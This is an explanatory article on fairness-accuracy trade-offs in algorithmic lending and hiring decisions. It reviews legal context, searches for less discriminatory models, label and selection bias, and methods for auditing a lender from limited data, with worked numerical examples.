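Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal commission that enforces employment discrimination law has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. Withdrawing them would not repeal the underlying statute. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections. For now, private claimants and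 states are more likely than federal agencies to bring claims about fairer models.

### Why measured performance is not enough

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that a claimant can almost always produce a model that looks better on existing data. Suppose a court measures accuracy on the records the lender used for training and disparity on the people who applied later. If no two applicants are identical, a claimant can propose a rule that approves everyone in the training records who repaid, rejects everyone in them who didn't, and approves all the later applicants. This rule has perfect accuracy on the training records and no disparity among the later applicants, but it is useless for lending.

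The lender learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan, so testing accuracy on the later applicants doesn't solve the problem. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected, on future applicants, to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A court would have to consider, for example, whether a claimant's complicated neural network had merely memorised the data.

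They also prove that deciding whether an alternative exists is NP-complete, even for a firm that knows the whole population's distribution, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The difficulty comes from requiring the same yes or no for everyone with the same features. If the firm may decide at random for some people, the feature-constrained linear program gives the answer. Even without randomness, an efficient algorithm can come as close as one likes to the smallest possible gap, so a firm that missed a large improvement cannot easily blame computational difficulty.

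### Searching by retraining

The simplest search is to train many similar models and keep the fairest. Laufer and colleagues tested it on Adult and German Credit by drawing 100 models from a pool of 10,000, choosing the one with the smallest gap on one part of the data and measuring it on another. On Adult, the chosen model's gap was smaller than the average model's by these amounts:

| Model and source of variation | Reduction in gap | Chosen model was the fairest on new data |
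|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | 4.5 points | 73% of searches |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | 1.7 points | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | 1.0 points | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seed | 0.6 points | 30% |

The random forests also became slightly more useful to the firm, by a measure that rewards true positives and penalises false positives, while the logistic regressions became less useful. On German Credit, which has far fewer records and started with a small gap, no reduction in the gap was statistically significant, and the search picked the fairest model less than 2% of the time.

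A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues argue against courts punishing firms for this.

Firms also object that such a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues give a rule for stopping. Suppose the firm has trained t acceptable models, and the smallest gap so far is u. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reduction from training one more is at most

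u × [1 − (1 + (t − 1)/δ)^(−1/(t − 1))]

The bracketed term limits the chance that the next model will be better, and u limits the size of the improvement. If the smallest gap is 10 points and δ is 0.05, the limit is 1.1 points after 61 models and 0.1 points after 1,001. The firm can stop when the limit falls below the reduction that would justify the cost of another model. The guarantee holds after every model, so the firm can decide after each one whether to continue. When the firm measures gaps on limited data, the guarantee also needs an assumption about how much of the best-looking models' apparent advantage is due to chance.

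The rule is cautious. In the experiments, the true expected reduction had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. Training about 4 million small models cost roughly $165 in computing time, although a lender's models would cost more. But the rule covers only repetitions of the same training procedure, so a much fairer model could still exist that uses other features or a different method.

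### Extrapolating the frontier from small models

A claimant may be unable to train even one model comparable to a large company's. Cen and colleagues suggest estimating the frontier from small models and showing that the company's model is far from it. They measure performance by cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model gives the true label a low probability. They measure unfairness by Δ, the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Rearranged, their formula for the lowest loss at each Δ is

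loss ≤ B − a[b log(1 − m) + (1 − b) log m] + (a/2)[bm/(1 − m) + (1 − b)(1 − m)/m] + a small error

where m = k − Δ. The constants a, b and k depend only on the population. B also depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data, and falls as either grows. A larger model or dataset therefore lowers the whole curve without changing its shape.

The claimant trains small models with different penalties on unfairness, fits the formula's constants to the results, and then enters the size of the company's model and the amount of its training data into the formula. There are seven constants to fit, including four that determine B, so the researchers say that seven small models can be enough. The company would have to disclose only its model's approximate size, the amount of training data, a small sample of that data and some test data.

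Unlike the marginals-only program, this formula gives an upper bound on the best model's loss. If the formula holds and the company's loss is higher at the same Δ, a better model exists. Cen and colleagues therefore call the method conservative. But the formula rests on strong assumptions. For example, group membership has to shift the log-odds of a positive label by the same amount for everyone, and the best models have to fall short of the ideal by the same amount at every level of fairness. The claimant must also estimate the constants, and an extrapolated curve can be too low. The researchers suggest choosing a curve that lies entirely below the observed results, which would make the company's model look further from the frontier. Fitting seven constants to seven models would also leave no results for checking the fit.

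Their experiments used only synthetic data, with 10,000 people and 20 features. They varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. The fitted curves had roughly the right shape, but several sets of constants fitted about equally well. The researchers don't know whether courts would accept such evidence, but suggest it could at least support a request for access to the company's model.

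### Upper bounds and trained alternatives as evidence

Almost any model can look improvable when judged by base rates alone. Laufer and colleagues use the groups' sizes and base rates to derive a threshold for a model's value to the firm. For any model below the threshold, some table of predictions has no selection-rate gap and serves the firm at least as well. If the firm values accuracy, the threshold for the 100 applicants is 88%, which is also the marginals-only program's result for exact demographic parity. They conclude that firms can rarely defend themselves by pointing to an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and parity, but add that a real model may not be able to produce the table.

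An upper bound above the lender's accuracy doesn't prove that anyone could build a better model. The existing model has an accuracy of 76% and a selection-rate gap of 12 points. Suppose a claimant argues that the lender could have reduced the gap to 11 points without losing accuracy. The marginals-only bound at 11 points is 92.4%, but if the lender knows only the group and the model's yes-or-no decision, the best possible accuracy at that gap is 75.7%, so the alternative the claimant describes doesn't exist.

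However, an upper bound on accuracy can help the lender. If the bound is below the lender's accuracy at every gap smaller than the lender's own, no classifier using those features would have been an alternative. The claimant would then have to argue that the lender should have used other features, or that its data were unrepresentative.

A trained model that matches the lender's accuracy and has a smaller gap on enough new applicants is direct evidence for the claimant that a fairer alternative exists, even if the formulas or the lender's own search suggested otherwise. It doesn't show whether the lender could have known about the alternative. Laufer and colleagues describe a firm with two models that look identical before use, one of which turns out to be fairer afterwards. They think a court should use only the data from before the models were used to judge whether the firm did something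 wrong, but all the data to decide which model it should use from then on.

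## What if the labels or group memberships are wrong or missing?

The programs so far take every recorded label and group membership as correct. But a lender's records may wrongly list some people as defaulters, and they contain no outcomes for the people it refused. Many lenders also don't know which group an applicant belongs to. These problems affect the fixed marginals, so they can put the frontier in the wrong place even if the optimisation is exact.

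### Wrong labels in one group

The records for the 100 applicants show 8 repayers in group 0. Suppose the true number is 20, and the records list the other 12 as defaulters because a collection agency logged their payments late. Group 1's labels are correct, so the true base rate is 50% in both groups.

A lender that approves exactly the true repayers selects half of each group. It makes no mistakes when judged by the true labels but 12 when judged by the records, which is the minimum that the marginals-only program gives for demographic parity. The apparent loss of accuracy comes entirely from errors in the records. A classifier that matches the records perfectly appears to satisfy equalized odds, but it approves only 40% of the true repayers in group 0, compared with all of those in group 1.

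Favier and Calders (2024) report in *Cherry on the Cake* that some researchers have challenged the fairness-accuracy trade-off as an illusion created by biased data. These researchers added errors to a dataset and found that fair models predicted the unbiased data better.

A fairness rule doesn't correct wrong labels by itself. To reach parity, the lender has to approve 12 of the 32 recorded defaulters in group 0. If it picks them at random, 4.5 of the 12 are true repayers on average. The lender therefore approves an average of 7.5 true defaulters and refuses 7.5 true repayers, for 15 real mistakes. It would have made only 12 by following the records. Parity improves the lender's real accuracy only if more than 6 of the 12 extra approvals go to true repayers, so the features must help it tell true repayers from true defaulters.

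The records would also look the same if all 32 people really had defaulted, in which case the 12 extra loans would lose money. Lenders, regulators and courts have to compare models using the recorded outcomes. Someone who wants to dismiss the measured loss of accuracy therefore needs outside evidence that the labels are wrong, such as an audit of the collection agency.

Favier and Calders accept that a lender may use different standards for different groups to compensate for biased data, but they argue that such bias doesn't justify cherry-picking, which means selecting a less promising person over a more promising one from the same group. They prove that, for many fairness rules, the optimal solution may require cherry-picking. The equalized-odds solution for the existing model, described earlier, cherry-picks in group 1, which errors in group 0's labels wouldn't justify.

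### Features that measure one group less clearly

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) assume that the labels are correct and look for bias in the features. An exam or credit record may measure one group less clearly than another because of past differences in opportunity or representation. Positives and negatives then overlap more in the less clearly measured group, so any classifier makes more mistakes on it.

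They measure the overlap with Chernoff information. If a group's features have distribution P₀ among negatives and P₁ among positives, it is

C = −min over u of log Σₓ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u, with u between 0 and 1

At the best u, the sum is 1 if the two distributions are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap. C is therefore zero for useless features and grows as the labels become easier to separate. When both labels are equally common, the most accurate classifier's false positive and false negative rates are each at most e^(−C).

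In their example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Positives average 4 in both groups, while negatives average 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 0. For two such curves with means d apart, C = d²/8, so C is 2 for group 1 and 9/8 for group 0.

The most accurate cutoff for each group is halfway between its two means, at 2 for group 1 and 2.5 for group 0. (Dutta and colleagues print 1.5 for group 0, but their other figures fit 2.5.) These cutoffs miss 2.3% of positives in group 1 and 6.7% in group 0, so they violate equal opportunity. Lowering group 0's cutoff to 2 makes the miss rates equal but misclassifies more negatives as positive. The table shows the results for group 0, with error rates calculated from the bell curves. The exponent is Dutta and colleagues' measure of accuracy, where higher is better.

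| Rule for group 0 | Positives missed | Negatives accepted | Error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 2.5, most accurate | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.125 |
| Cutoff 2, equal opportunity | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 0.5 |
| Cutoff 2, on ideal data | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2 |

In the ideal data, group 0's negatives average 0, as in group 1, so the fair cutoff is also the most accurate. Dutta and colleagues prove that such data always exist when the groups differ in Chernoff information, and conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data.

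The theorem supports that conclusion less than it may seem to, because ideal data always exist, whether or not the exam is biased. If group 0's negatives really do score a point higher, 15.9% of them pass by mistake, regardless of what would have happened with other data. Dutta and colleagues also point out that more than one set of ideal distributions can meet their conditions, so the data don't determine which correction is right.

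They also suggest collecting more features as a remedy for "the real world that we must work in". A new feature raises a group's Chernoff information exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing features don't. Suppose group 0 takes a second test, on which negatives average 1 and positives 2. The group's Chernoff information rises from 1.125 to 1.25. Under equal opportunity, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.68 and the error falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. Unlike switching to ideal data, adding the feature reduces the number of real people who get the wrong decision.

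### Steering the data towards a fair distribution

In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) look for the ideal distribution closest to the real one. They call a distribution ideal if the best classifier on it is exactly fair, no matter how false positives and false negatives are weighted. Unlike the earlier programs, theirs changes the population instead of the predictions.

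For one score with a bell curve for each group and label, they prove that a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if and only if the groups have:

- the same distance between the means of positives and negatives, relative to the spread
- the same ratio between the spreads of positives and negatives
- the same odds of a positive label

The 100 applicants fail the last condition whatever their features, because the odds of repaying are 1 to 4 in group 0 and 1 to 1 in group 1. A weighting method by Kamiran and Calders fixes this by giving both groups a base rate of 38%. It counts each repayer in group 0 as 1.9 people and each defaulter as 0.775, and uses other weights in group 1. The steering program then changes the features as little as possible, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The problem is convex if only the disadvantaged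 group's features change.

In the exam example, with all four combinations of group and label equally common, their formulas move group 0's averages from 1 and 4 to 0.82 and 4.18 and reduce the spread from 1 to 0.84. The most accurate cutoff on these new data misses 2.3% of positives in each group. But that cutoff is 2.5, as before, so it still misses 6.7% of the real positives in group 0.

Fairness on the steered data therefore doesn't guarantee fairness on the original data. The paper proves that the gap in true positive rates on the original data is at most √(8 × KL divergence). In the exam example, a divergence of only 0.022 gives a limit of 42 percentage points, while the true gap is 4.4. Dutta and colleagues avoid the problem by also requiring the best classifier on the ideal data to be fair on the given data.

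Steering can still help in practice. The researchers applied it to the language model Llama-2 7B's internal representations of short biographies, and then predicted each person's profession. The gap in true positive rates between women and men narrowed for every profession. All the methods they compared had similar accuracy, between 77% and 79%.

They also suggest measuring bias in data by the KL divergence to the nearest ideal distribution. This measure would count any real difference in base rates as bias, so it can't show whether the labels or features are wrong.

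### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

Researchers call the lack of outcomes for refused applicants the selective labels problem. It differs from the problem of missing feature values because the lender's decisions determine which labels are missing. It also arises in courts, which can observe whether a defendant offends before trial only if they release the defendant.

Suppose the example classifier with 85% accuracy made the past decisions on the 100 applicants:

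| | Repaid | Defaulted | Refused, outcome unknown | Possible base rate | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 15% to 90% | 20% |
| Group 1 | 27 | 6 | 27 | 45% to 90% | 50% |

The two base rates could differ by anywhere from 0 to 75 points, so the minimum error at exact demographic parity, computed from the marginals alone, could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. If the lender assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones in the same group, it estimates base rates of 60% and 82% and a minimum error of 8.7%, but the true minimum is 12%. The assumption fails because the classifier approved people who were more likely to repay.

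Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show what one can conclude without any such assumption. They consider algorithms whose features exclude group membership, and judge each by its error in each of two groups and the gap between the groups' selection rates. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm using the same features does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one.

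The unknown outcomes can be filled in infinitely many ways, and each gives a different frontier. Liu and his co-authors need to check only one of them to find out whether any puts the lender's current algorithm on its frontier. They check the case where the current algorithm would have been right about everyone whose outcome is unknown. This is the hardest case for a rival algorithm, because the rival is wrong whenever the two disagree about such a person. If a rival still beats the current algorithm in this case, it does so however the outcomes are filled in.

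For example, suppose the current algorithm refuses 20 people with the same features, 10 from each group. Loan officers had overruled it and lent to some of them:

| Loans in each group of 10 | Repaid | Defaulted | Unknown | Extra correct decisions from approving all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 to 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 to 8 |

With eight loans in each group, approving everyone gains at least four correct decisions per group, even if both people with unknown outcomes would have defaulted. With six loans, the gain could be zero. Approving ten people from each group also raises the selection rate more in the smaller group. If that group had the lower rate, the gap narrows, unless the change is large enough to reverse it.

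The method also finds the rival with the largest guaranteed improvement:

J* = max over rivals of the smallest value of (current error − rival's error)

To find J*, take each rival's smallest error reduction across both groups and all possible values of the missing outcomes, then take the largest of these among rivals whose selection-rate gap is no wider than the current algorithm's. This is a convex problem with only two unknowns. If J* is above zero, a single rival reduces both groups' errors by at least that much, whatever the missing outcomes are, which would be strong evidence of a less discriminatory alternative. If J* is zero, the current algorithm might be on the frontier, but the data don't prove this.

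Liu and colleagues also describe the set of all points that could be on the frontier for some assignment of values to the missing outcomes. Different points may require different values, so a curve drawn through this set may not be the frontier for any one population.

The results without assumptions cover only yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by mistakes and fairness by selection rates. They also require data with some repayments and some defaults for every kind of applicant, which a lender doesn't have if it has never lent to people with a certain combination of features.

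If outcomes are missing at random among people with the same features, weighting each known outcome by one divided by its chance of being observed recovers the frontier, apart from sampling error. For example, if half the applicants with certain features received loans, each of those loans counts twice. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on something outside the records, such as an interview, that also predicts repayment.

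Liu and colleagues have not yet reported results on real data, so it isn't known how often J* would be above zero for an actual lender. In their October 2026 draft, they describe software and empirical applications as under development.

### Auditing a company from published totals

An outsider, like the auditor described earlier, may know even less than the lender. Suppose the auditor knows only that the lender approves 10% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, and that the base rates are 20% and 50%. From these rates, the auditor can calculate the highest possible accuracy for each gap in true positive rates.

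Let p be a group's base rate, s its selection rate and t its true positive rate. Refused repayers make up p − pt of the group, and approved defaulters make up s − pt, so

error rate of the group = p + s − 2pt

This is 0.3 − 0.4t₀ in group 0 and 1 − t₁ in group 1. Weighting the groups by size gives

total error = 0.4(0.3 − 0.4t₀) + 0.6(1 − t₁) = 0.72 − 0.16t₀ − 0.6t₁

Higher true positive rates mean fewer mistakes. But the lender approves only half as many people in group 0 as would repay, so t₀ can't exceed 0.5. Write g for the gap t₁ − t₀. Substituting t₁ = t₀ + g gives 0.72 − 0.76t₀ − 0.6g, which is lowest at t₀ = 0.5:

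least error = 0.34 − 0.6g, for g between 0 and 0.5

| Gap in true positive rates | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66% |
| 10 points | 72% |
| 40 points | 90% |
| 50 points | 96% |

If the lender advertises an accuracy of 90%, its true positive rates must differ between groups by at least 40 percentage points. If it claims to satisfy equal opportunity, its accuracy is at most 66%. It can't satisfy equalized odds, because the selection rates would then require a true positive rate of 117%.

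This is the marginals-only program with the selection rates added to the fixed marginals. It gives the auditor evidence about the classifier the lender uses now, but it doesn't show whether a better one exists.

Sabato and Yom-Tov (2020) introduced a general method of this kind for yes-or-no predictions and any number of groups. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, extend it to more than two labels. They measure violations of equalized odds by the share of the population that a classifier treats differently from a common baseline. The baseline gives everyone with the same true label the same chance of approval, and they choose it to make that share as small as possible.

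For the example classifier with 85% accuracy, the best baseline approves 90% of repayers and 12.5% of defaulters. Group 0's true positive rate is 75%, which is the rate the lender would get by applying the baseline to 6.67 of the group's 8 repayers and refusing the other 1.33. Group 1's false positive rate is 20%, which is the rate the lender would get by applying the baseline to 27.43 of the group's 30 defaulters and approving the other 2.57. The classifier therefore treats 3.9% of applicants differently from the baseline. This measure of unfairness can be compared with the error rate because both are shares of the population.

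An auditor who doesn't know the error rates can look for the smallest possible value of

β × unfairness + (1 − β) × error

among all tables that match the known base rates and selection rates. Setting β to 0 gives the smallest possible error, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible unfairness. The values in between trace out a curve that the real classifier can't be below. With two labels, the algorithm finds the smallest value to any chosen precision. With more labels, it finds a good solution that may not be the best, so it may overstate how unfair the classifier must be.

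Sabato and colleagues tested how close the bounds are to the true unfairness by training more than 800 classifiers on 1990 census records and comparing people who worked in different US states. The smallest possible unfairness was typically 48% of the true value for linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees. The bounds can be much looser when there are two groups and almost everyone belongs to one of them.

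The method is more useful for ruling classifiers out. Sabato and her co-authors built simple classifiers that flagged Bing users as having a certain cancer if they searched for phrases such as "I have" followed by its name. They had no medical records for these users, but they knew how common each cancer was in every state. They discarded 8 of the 18 classifiers because these flagged fewer than half or more than twice as many people as they should have. For the others, they calculated the least possible unfairness between states as a percentage of the cancer's overall rate. This minimum was 12% for breast cancer and 35% for stomach cancer. They picked the lung cancer classifier as the most promising for further study, while many of the others were certain to do badly on both accuracy and fairness.

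They also analysed ten polls from the 2016 US presidential election as if each came from a classifier that predicted individual votes. One poll from November 6 could have had a lower error than another from the same day, but only by treating at least 5% of people differently from the baseline.

### Inferring group membership from a second dataset

Lenders that are not allowed to ask about race sometimes have to estimate it from other information. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), by Kallus, Mao and Zhou, deals with an auditor who has the lender's decisions in one dataset and people's groups in another. Both datasets also contain a proxy for the group, such as where people live.

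The auditor therefore knows how many people in each district got loans and how many belong to each group, but not how the two overlap. This is again a search over joint distributions with fixed marginals, carried out separately for each value of the proxy. If a district has n people, of whom m belong to group 0 and k got loans, then

max(0, k + m − n) ≤ approvals in group 0 ≤ min(k, m)

Take the two districts from the earlier example and suppose the lender follows the existing model:

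| District | Group 0 | Group 1 | Approved | Possible approvals in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 32 | 12 | 18.2 | 6.2 to 18.2 |
| South | 8 | 48 | 27.0 | 0 to 8 |

Across all districts, group 0 received between 6.2 and 26.2 of the 45.2 loans. Its selection rate could therefore be anywhere from 50 percentage points below group 1's to 34 points above it, and the true rate is 12 points below. The two datasets aren't enough to tell which group the lender favours, even though district correctly predicts group for 80% of applicants.

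A common shortcut assumes that both groups have the same chance of approval within a district. For these applicants, that gives a gap of only 4.2 points. The estimate is precise but wrong, and more data wouldn't correct it, because the model approves group 1 more often within each district.

A better proxy narrows the range. If the north contained 95% of group 0 and 5% of group 1, the gap would be between 0.6 and 21.4 points. The auditor could then conclude that group 0 has the lower selection rate, though not by how much.

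Gaps in true positive rates are harder to bound, because the number of repayers in each group is also unknown. To find a group's lowest possible true positive rate, the auditor combines the smallest possible number of approved repayers with the largest possible number of refused repayers:

lowest rate = fewest approved repayers / (fewest approved repayers + most refused repayers)

The highest rate comes from reversing the two. For the original districts, the true positive rate in group 1 could be anywhere from 41 points below group 0's to 100 points above it, while the actual gap is 10 points. To check equal opportunity with data like these, an auditor needs a much better proxy or a sample of applicants willing to state their group.
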